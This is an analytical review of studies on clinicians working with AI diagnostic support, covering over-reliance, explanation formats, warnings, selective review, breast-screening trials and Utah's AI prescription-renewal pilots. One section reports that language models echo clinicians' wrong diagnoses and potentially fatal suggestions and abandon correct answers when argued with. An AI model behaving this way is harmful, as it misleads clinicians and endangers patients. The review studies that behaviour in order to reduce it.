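
### Findings that recur across studies

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of what makes AI assistance work better or worse for health professionals. Each study had at least 30 participants. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and only three used a language model, perhaps because the search ended in May 2025.

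Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, and in ten of eleven, clinicians' prior attitudes predicted how readily they accepted recommendations. Neither result shows how clinicians should review recommendations. None of the studies tested whether a more favourable attitude to AI led to better decisions.

AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two. Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts tend to accept less advice, which protects them from the AI's errors but also makes them reject some of its correct advice. By the break-even rule, accepting less advice helps only if the expert is accurate enough relative to the AI, and the specialists in the kidney trial were not.

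The review found less evidence on specific practices. Nineteen studies tested explanations, with conflicting results. Two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was, and one tested whether the clinician or the AI should give an opinion first. Another found that clinicians agreed with advice more often when it was phrased as an instruction than when it neutrally described a finding. No study in the review gave clinicians feedback on their performance. The prostate MRI study did, but with only eight radiologists it would have been too small to include.

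Jackson and colleagues want researchers to aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept a recommendation only when they should. This is a sensible goal, but clinicians still need a way to tell which recommendations to accept.

### The order of opinions

Clinicians may anchor on whichever answer comes first, their own or the AI's. But seeing the AI's answer first may also help them consider a diagnosis they would have missed.

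Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting the AI before answering with consulting it afterward. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary reference sources, gave the AI both the case and their answer, and then kept or revised their answer.

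The AI could also combine the two opinions in a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and the main evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the AI about anything in the table.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, first answers without AI | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
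| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives a score of 90% for AI alone, which appears to be the median. Neither group outscored AI alone or differed significantly from it, so the trial found augmentation but no sign of complementarity.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Those parts of the score are the closest to a clinical decision, but this was one of several comparisons, so the result is suggestive at best. Jackson and colleagues found only one study of order, by Cabitza and others, and it also favoured showing the AI's answer first.

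When the AI is usually right, starting from its answer is a good habit, but it might be a bad one with a weaker system. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial provides little evidence about how either order affects a physician whose AI is wrong. In the AI-second group, reading the AI's response raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases but lowered it in 12. In the prostate study, *c* and *h* were similar in both orders, but the radiologists received feedback between the two.

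The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of physicians who knew they could revise them later, not from a separate unaided group. The increase to 82% therefore includes anything they would have gained from a second look without AI. As in the kidney trial, the comparison between randomised groups (75% against 85%) is safer to rely on. The baseline is close to the 74% that unaided physicians scored in the trial by Goh and colleagues, which suggests these physicians did not hold back much on their first attempt.

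The gain of 7 to 10 points was well above the 2 points in that earlier trial, although the AI alone was no more accurate. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so they can't tell whether the design or some other difference between the trials caused the larger gain. For example, about 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

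The synthesis probably wasn't the main cause. It was optional in the AI-first group, which did at least as well as the AI-second group, and the AI failed to display it in 10% of the AI-second cases. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone in this trial gave the AI the full case and received a full analysis, while physicians in the earlier trial used GPT-4 however they liked. This explanation is also uncertain, because Barone and colleagues describe an analysis of chat logs in which pasting in the whole case showed no advantage.

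### The clinician's influence on the AI

In the AI-second group, the AI read the physician's answer before giving its own, so its opinion was not independent. In a sample of 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answer did not reliably prevent this.

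As in the model of Amin and colleagues, a physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may be counting her own idea twice, because the AI has merely repeated it.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulated exchanges based on 61 published cases. They tested 21 variants of eight language models. Each model first analysed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. A misleading version left out that diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take.

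Seeing the expert's list raised the rate at which the models' own lists included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that increase is copying, since the expert had already supplied the answer. The misleading list lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without a reasoning stage and between 1.7 and 4.4 points when it reasoned first.

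The trial by Everett and colleagues used a model closely related to GPT-4o, which was the most easily misled model in these simulations. A newer model might therefore give better second opinions than the trial suggests.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. A plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis changed GPT-4o's correct answer 97% of the time, and an argument for the right diagnosis changed its wrong answer every time. A clinician therefore learns almost nothing from its agreement about whether she is right. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time. A clinician gets a more independent opinion from such a model, but she can seldom correct it by arguing.

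Models can also repeat wrong suggestions about what to do next. Of the misleading suggestions that clinicians rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once over 20 runs, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies. For three models, they added a sentence in which the clinician said she was not confident in her reasoning. The models then recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading list, and they benefited just as much from the expert's list. Clinicians often feel sure of themselves when they are wrong, but software could add the sentence to every case. Even with the sentence added, GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous suggestions.

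Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. The share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through fell from 32% to 5%, averaged across the models, but the filter kept only about 73% of an expert's helpful suggestions.

For models that readily agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before telling it what the clinician thinks. The clinician can still form her opinion first, as long as she records it where the AI can't read it and compares the two afterwards. The kidney trial worked this way, and its clinicians still rejected much of the right advice. Independent opinions make a disagreement more informative, but the clinician still has to decide which one is right.

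### Explanations

An explanation gives the clinician claims to check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, one physician noticed that the AI had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, thirteen measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that performance got worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations of a particular recommendation worked better than general information about how the model works.

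In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw, respectively, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought").

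The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and the list by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0), but both gains could be due to chance.

However, the formats also differed in how often the AI was right, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning changed its answers as well as its explanations. Its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the bare format, and 13 with the list, counting only the first diagnosis listed. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step format therefore had better advice than those who saw the list, which could explain much of their lead.

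To check this, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Radiologists were right in 94% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 78% without AI. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues rightly point out that this check removes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most, but those are also the cases in which some radiologists received right advice and others received wrong advice. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format, although 20 cases are very few for separating the effect of the format from that of the AI's correctness.

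The study also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. The ranges below cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong:

| Format | Followed the AI when its diagnosis was wrong | Followed the AI when its diagnosis was right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91% to 94% |

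Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. If the reasoning helped, it probably made correct advice more convincing, which reduces under-reliance but not over-reliance.

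The list's poor result is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five appears to cover every possibility. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, and radiologists could have found it without looking elsewhere. They may have trusted the ranking. The rates for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, so one unusually misleading scan could change them considerably.

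### Confirmed examples of the same diagnosis

Another way to help a clinician check a diagnosis is to show her what it looks like in other patients. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 options, with three X-rays in each of four conditions: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the AI's diagnosis with a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays from other patients in whom physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The researchers chose images so that the AI was right about two-thirds of them.

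| Physicians' accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| With a map of influential areas | 65% | 25% |
| With four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples outperformed the other formats. But the advantage over the diagnosis alone was 5 points at most, and each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference.

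The example images may have had little chance to help physicians catch the AI's errors, because the software retrieved examples only of the diagnosis the AI suggested. If that diagnosis was wrong, the physician saw four clear pictures of a disease the patient didn't have and none of the actual disease. Showing examples of the two or three most likely diagnoses would let the physician compare them.

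Solomon and colleagues also infer that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because their accuracy was about the same as without AI. Another explanation is that these X-rays were very hard to read. Physicians without AI were right only 24% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

### Confidence ratings and warnings

Software can flag which recommendations to check, instead of helping the clinician check every one. The simplest signal is the AI's confidence. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this signal. In one, clinicians diagnosed better when they could see the AI's confidence, but they did worse when that confidence was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, explanations of low-confidence recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

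*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning from other AI models. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green traffic light. The software averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

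Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, found that errors in half of the suggestions lowered scores by 14 points. If the errors were about as damaging this time, the warnings recovered roughly half of the loss.

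The 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't give the effect on *c* or *h*. If the warnings made no difference when ChatGPT was right, they added about 15 points when it was wrong. They could also have led physicians to doubt some right recommendations, offset by a larger gain on the wrong ones. Physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the traffic light together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

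Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes on its own. If ChatGPT gets a case wrong, the three checking models may make the same mistake, just as two neural networks misread the same distorted photograph in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The light would then be green for a wrong recommendation, giving the physician even more reason to accept it.

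The proportion of wrong recommendations also matters. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in this trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If only 3% are wrong, 1,000 cases produce 24 justified red lights and 97 false alarms, so only 20% are justified. Physicians might soon learn to ignore the red lights, or might start to override right recommendations.

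A physician may not need to be the one who responds to the warning. If three other models can identify a recommendation as probably wrong, they may also be able to generate a better one. To add value, physicians with warnings would then have to outperform a system that uses the same ratings to improve its answers, which this trial did not test.

### Hiding unreliable predictions

Software can also withhold a prediction when its estimated reliability is low, which is called selective prediction. People who estimate the benefits from old data usually assume that when a prediction is withheld, clinicians decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from nine US states.

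Each participant read nine vignettes based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each contributing. The first three vignettes came without AI. For the other six, the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced most of the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest.

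These are the results for the predictions that the software could hide:

| | Right diagnoses | Condition absent but diagnosed | Condition present but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Unreliable predictions shown | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Unreliable predictions hidden | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions brought overall accuracy almost back to its level without AI. It also seems to have led clinicians to make fewer false diagnoses than without AI but miss more real ones. Jabbour and colleagues report an 18% relative increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments had a statistically significant relative increase of 35%.

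Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the increase in missed diagnoses. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions whose predictions they could still see. But the vignettes without AI always came first, so tiredness or a change in how participants approached the later cases could also have contributed. Clinicians missed nearly as many diagnoses when the AI showed its wrong predictions (44%) as when it hid them (46%). The increase may therefore have had more to do with having the AI, or with being further into the survey, than with hiding the predictions.

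The trial also tested a much better way of hiding predictions than any hospital could buy. The researchers used the correct answers to choose 28 predictions to hide, which were right only about 10% of the time. Each prediction amounted to a yes or no for one condition, so software that could identify a group of predictions that were wrong nine times in ten could reverse them and be right nine times in ten. Real software is more likely to hide predictions that are only about as accurate as a coin toss, along with some that are right and would have helped. It will also miss errors it makes confidently.

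Even if a system identified wrong predictions perfectly, hiding them could do little more than restore the decisions clinicians would have made alone, which were right only 66% of the time in this trial. Hiding predictions is therefore most useful when clinicians are good at the cases where the AI is unreliable. Seeing the unreliable predictions lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points among physicians and about 21 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Hiding them may protect the second group more, but the trial was too small to test that difference.

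### The practices side by side

Several entries in the table are unknown because only some of these studies separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The missing entries can't be inferred from a gain in the overall score.

| Practice | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's opinion before the clinician's (Everett and colleagues) | Unknown | Unknown; overall scores similar in both orders | Vignettes, 70 physicians | Weak: one trial, too small to detect a modest difference |
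| Synthesis of both opinions (Everett and colleagues) | Unknown | Unknown | Same trial | Very weak: no group went without it by design |
| AI analyses the case before learning the clinician's opinion (Lopez and colleagues) | Unknown; stops the AI repeating the clinician's mistakes | Unknown | Simulated exchanges, 21 model variants | Good that opinions steer many models; none on clinicians' decisions |
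| Step-by-step explanation (Spitzer and colleagues) | About the same as a bare diagnosis | Possibly lower | Published cases with scans, 101 radiologists | Weak: the AI's accuracy varied with the format |
| List of five diagnoses (Spitzer and colleagues) | Probably higher | Little change or slightly higher | Same trial | Weak, for the same reason |
| Confirmed examples (Solomon and colleagues) | No clear change | Possibly lower | Chest X-rays, 69 physicians | Weak: small differences, wide margins of error |
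| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) | Probably lower | Unknown | Vignettes with errors in half, 72 physicians | Moderate for planted errors; untested on a model's own errors |
| Hiding unreliable predictions (Jabbour and colleagues) | Lower | Unknown; right predictions mostly stayed visible | Vignettes, 259 clinicians | Moderate, but only for hand-picked errors |

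## Dividing cases between the system and clinicians

In all the review practices in that table, a clinician looks at every case. A hospital can instead use a rule that sends some cases to the system alone, some to one clinician and some to several.

The reviewer from the earlier example corrects 40% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers. When the system was right in 970 of 1,000 cases, her review of all of them lowered the number of correct answers to 953. If the system can mark 200 cases as uncertain, with 26 of its 30 errors among them, and she reviews only those, she makes about 10 corrections and 5 harmful overrides. The number of correct answers then rises to 975. The improvement comes from leaving the other 800 cases alone, where she would have fixed one or two errors and wrongly overridden 24 correct answers.

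This example assumes that she is as good at the uncertain cases as at the rest. If they are hard for her too, and her harmful override rate on them is 6%, the gain disappears.

### Score, threshold, route and safety check

A routing rule starts with a score for each case. A risk score estimates how likely the patient is to have the disease, while a confidence score estimates how likely the system's answer is to be right. An obvious tumour would score high on both. Someone then chooses one or more thresholds that determine each case's route. Finally, a safety check looks for mistakes that the route would let through. It might be an alert when a clinician dismisses a case that the system rates as suspicious, a random sample of unread cases, or a count of patients who later fall ill.

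The invented figures below are for 100,000 women who have mammograms, 600 of whom have breast cancer. Two radiologists read every mammogram that scores above the threshold, and nobody reads the rest.

| Mammograms below the threshold | Cancers among them | Readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 70,000 | 30 | 60,000 |
| 90,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

The first change to the threshold saves 10,000 readings for each mammogram with cancer that goes unread. The last change saves only about 570, because the additional mammograms left unread are more likely to show cancer. Radiologists would have missed some of these cancers even if they had read the mammograms.

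A hospital can also use the threshold to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so that every mammogram is still read by at least one. If 90,000 of 100,000 mammograms fall below the threshold and are read once, and the other 10,000 are read twice, the total is 110,000 readings, 45% fewer than if all were read twice.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

Double reading is standard in European breast screening programmes. The MASAI trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested an arrangement much like the one just described. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read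 those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (7.2% of the total).

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. They still decided whom to recall for further tests, and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. They used this discretion even for women with the highest scores (about 1% of the total). Under the protocol, they were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

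| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings, and the small difference in recalls could be due to chance. The routing explains the reduced workload but probably not the extra cancers, since removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more. The marks and visible scores are more likely explanations, but the trial tested the whole package, so it can't separate the effects of each part.

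The gain also grew during the trial. Sánchez reports that in the interim results for the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. For the overall gain to reach 29%, AI-supported reading must have found about 60% more cancers than reading without AI among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the system, but the increase could also be due to chance.

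Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis. They are a good check on any routing rule because they surface whether or not a radiologist looked closely. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit. AI-supported reading is therefore unlikely to be much worse on this measure. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", goes further than this result supports, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

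Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening and interval cancers together totaled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Two randomly assigned groups should have had about the same number of cancers, and chance doesn't readily explain a gap of 65. AI-supported reading therefore seems to have found cancers that would otherwise have come to light at a later screening round, or never. Finding a cancer earlier may help the woman, but sensitivity rises just as much when screening leads to treatment for a cancer that would not have harmed her.

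The types of cancer found support the more hopeful reading. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive growths most associated with overtreatment. Neither paper reports deaths from breast cancer.

### The German PRAIM study

Because a radiologist read every mammogram, MASAI can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones. PRAIM, a larger German study, gives some idea. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 461,818 of the 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and either could use viewing software with an AI system called Vara. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom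 at least one radiologist used that software.

Vara tagged 57% of all mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms that a radiologist judged unsuspicious but Vara rated as highly suspicious: an alert pointed to the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 women and changed their assessment for 1,077, of whom 204 turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, since the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

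After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

These results depend on the adjustment, because nobody assigned women to groups at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing which software to use. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features that help with suspicious images. Eisemann and colleagues found this during the study and changed their analysis to weight the groups so that they matched on which radiologists read the images and whether Vara had tagged them as normal. The AI group had clearly more recalls before weighting (44.5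 against 38.4 per 1,000) and slightly fewer afterwards.

Weighting can only remove differences that researchers have recorded. Eisemann and colleagues checked for leftover bias by analysing a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. The difference was only 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias large enough to account for much of the benefit remains possible. In MASAI, a computer allocated each examination at random after the images were taken, so radiologists' habits could not affect which group a woman joined.

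PRAIM's most useful figures for deciding which cases clinicians should review come from the 154,891 women in the AI group whose mammograms Vara tagged as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every six recalls in the rest of the AI group. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, reading every tagged mammogram twice would take roughly 170 hours for each cancer found. Reviewing the tagged mammograms still reduces harm overall if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Many women might well accept that ratio, but radiologists could also use the time to find cancers elsewhere.

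Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found. Cancers that both the radiologists and Vara missed would show up later as interval cancers, which the study had not yet measured.

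The tag may also have affected the radiologists. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged mammograms. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, but they found 20. The word "normal" may have made them less alert, but they recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group than in the control group, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The numbers are small, and the same self-selection by radiologists affects them.

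AI can also replace one of the two readers, as in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study cited by Eisemann and colleagues. This arrangement found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how researchers in the same study also tried adding AI to two radiologists. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it.

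### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold usually sends clinicians the cases that are difficult for the system, which helps only if clinicians do better than the system on those cases. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google described in 2023, instead learns the threshold from past cases with known outcomes. It uses the AI's score for each case and the decision clinicians made without AI to find the range of scores in which clinicians were more often right, and it defers to them only in that range. It doesn't need the images or any change to the underlying AI.

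On stored British mammograms, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% compared with double reading, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On stored chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These calculations assume that clinicians would decide the deferred cases as they had before, which the experiment on hiding unreliable predictions gives some reason to doubt. No prospective trial of CoDoC seems to have followed. In PRAIM, Vara also gave an opinion only when confident, but radiologists still read every case.

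Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, recently tested a simpler form of deferral on the records of 546 past emergency admissions. Their system, Decision2Care, requests test results, chooses a diagnosis and estimates its own confidence. It was right in 475 cases and wrong in 71. With a threshold that kept about half the cases, it retained 269 and flagged 277 for a clinician:

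| | Right | Wrong | Odds that the system is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained by the system | 265 | 4 | 66 to 1 |
| Flagged for a clinician | 210 | 67 | 3.1 to 1 |
| All cases | 475 | 71 | 6.7 to 1 |

By the break-even rule, a clinician reviewing every case would need a correction rate 6.7 times her harmful override rate. If she reviewed only the flagged cases, 3.1 times would be enough. Even some of the radiologists who lowered an AI's accuracy in earlier studies would have met that standard. But nobody reviewed the flagged cases in this study, so we don't know how well clinicians would have done on them. All the patients also had one of 12 diseases, whereas a real emergency department sees many people with none of them.

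### Review after the system's consultation

Hospitals can also divide the steps of a single case. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers tested a restricted version of AMIE that interviewed patients by text but could not give them individual medical advice. It wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient, all for a primary care physician to edit and authorise.

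The study used 60 simulated scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians conducted the interviews under the same restrictions, and other physicians reviewed their work in the same way. AMIE took better histories and wrote better drafts, and the final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing its work took physicians less time than consultations had taken in earlier research. But the human interviewers worked under rules designed for an AI, so the results probably understate their abilities, as the researchers acknowledge. Since every group had a physician reviewer, the better final decisions are mainly evidence of better drafts.

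A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), tested AMIE with real patients. One hundred adults talked to it by text before an appointment at a US academic medical centre. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. This is an encouraging result for the interviews, but live supervision is much more demanding than later sign-off, and the study had no comparison group.

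### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. The system checks the patient's identity and past prescriptions, asks about side effects and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The first routing decision is which drugs are eligible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 long-term medicines that excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's suspension, arguing that renewals require clinical reassessment. The memorandum, published in May, proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding screening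 questions for patients on blood thinners. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

In the first phase, a licensed physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, although press reports have often called the system autonomous. The pilot was still in that phase in May, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, describes the same requirement. Accounts differ on how long the requirement lasts. HLTH (2026) says it covers the first 250 renewals, followed by checks on 10% of cases and later by random audits. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says 250 patients, and Medical Economics (2026) says 250 renewals in each class of drug. The difference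 matters because a count across all classes might include very few renewals of the riskiest drugs. Even if physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered this overcautious about a third of the time.

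So out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and a physician would want to know more before approving 65 of them. If physicians checked a random 10% of the recommended renewals, they would see six or seven of those 65, and the rest would go straight to the pharmacy. That may do little harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated none of the early disagreements between its system and physicians as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", though this is the company's own assessment.

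Agreement is also weak evidence here, because physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. According to the memorandum, the system relies on a record of which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. That record doesn't reliably show declining kidney function, a recent hospital stay or a new pregnancy. If the patient doesn't mention such a change, both the AI and the reviewing physician can miss it. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their full medical record or accept a free video appointment, while letting them decline both.

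Utah has since approved more pilots with staged review. In one, which began in October 2026, an app made by Nolla Health prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot, in which August AI will refill long-term prescriptions. Clinicians will review refills before they are issued, and will switch to reviewing them afterward only in later phases.

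### When selective review is worth the risk

Selective review beats universal review when most of the system's errors fall in a small share of cases that the score can identify, and clinicians do well on those cases. Either condition can fail. In Decision2Care's four confident errors, a single imaging report had raised the system's confidence in the wrong diagnosis. When Bao and colleagues replaced decisive test results with normal ones, the system kept only 4% of cases instead of half, as a good safety check should. But about 16% of the diagnoses it kept were wrong, and under a strict routing rule no clinician would have seen those errors.

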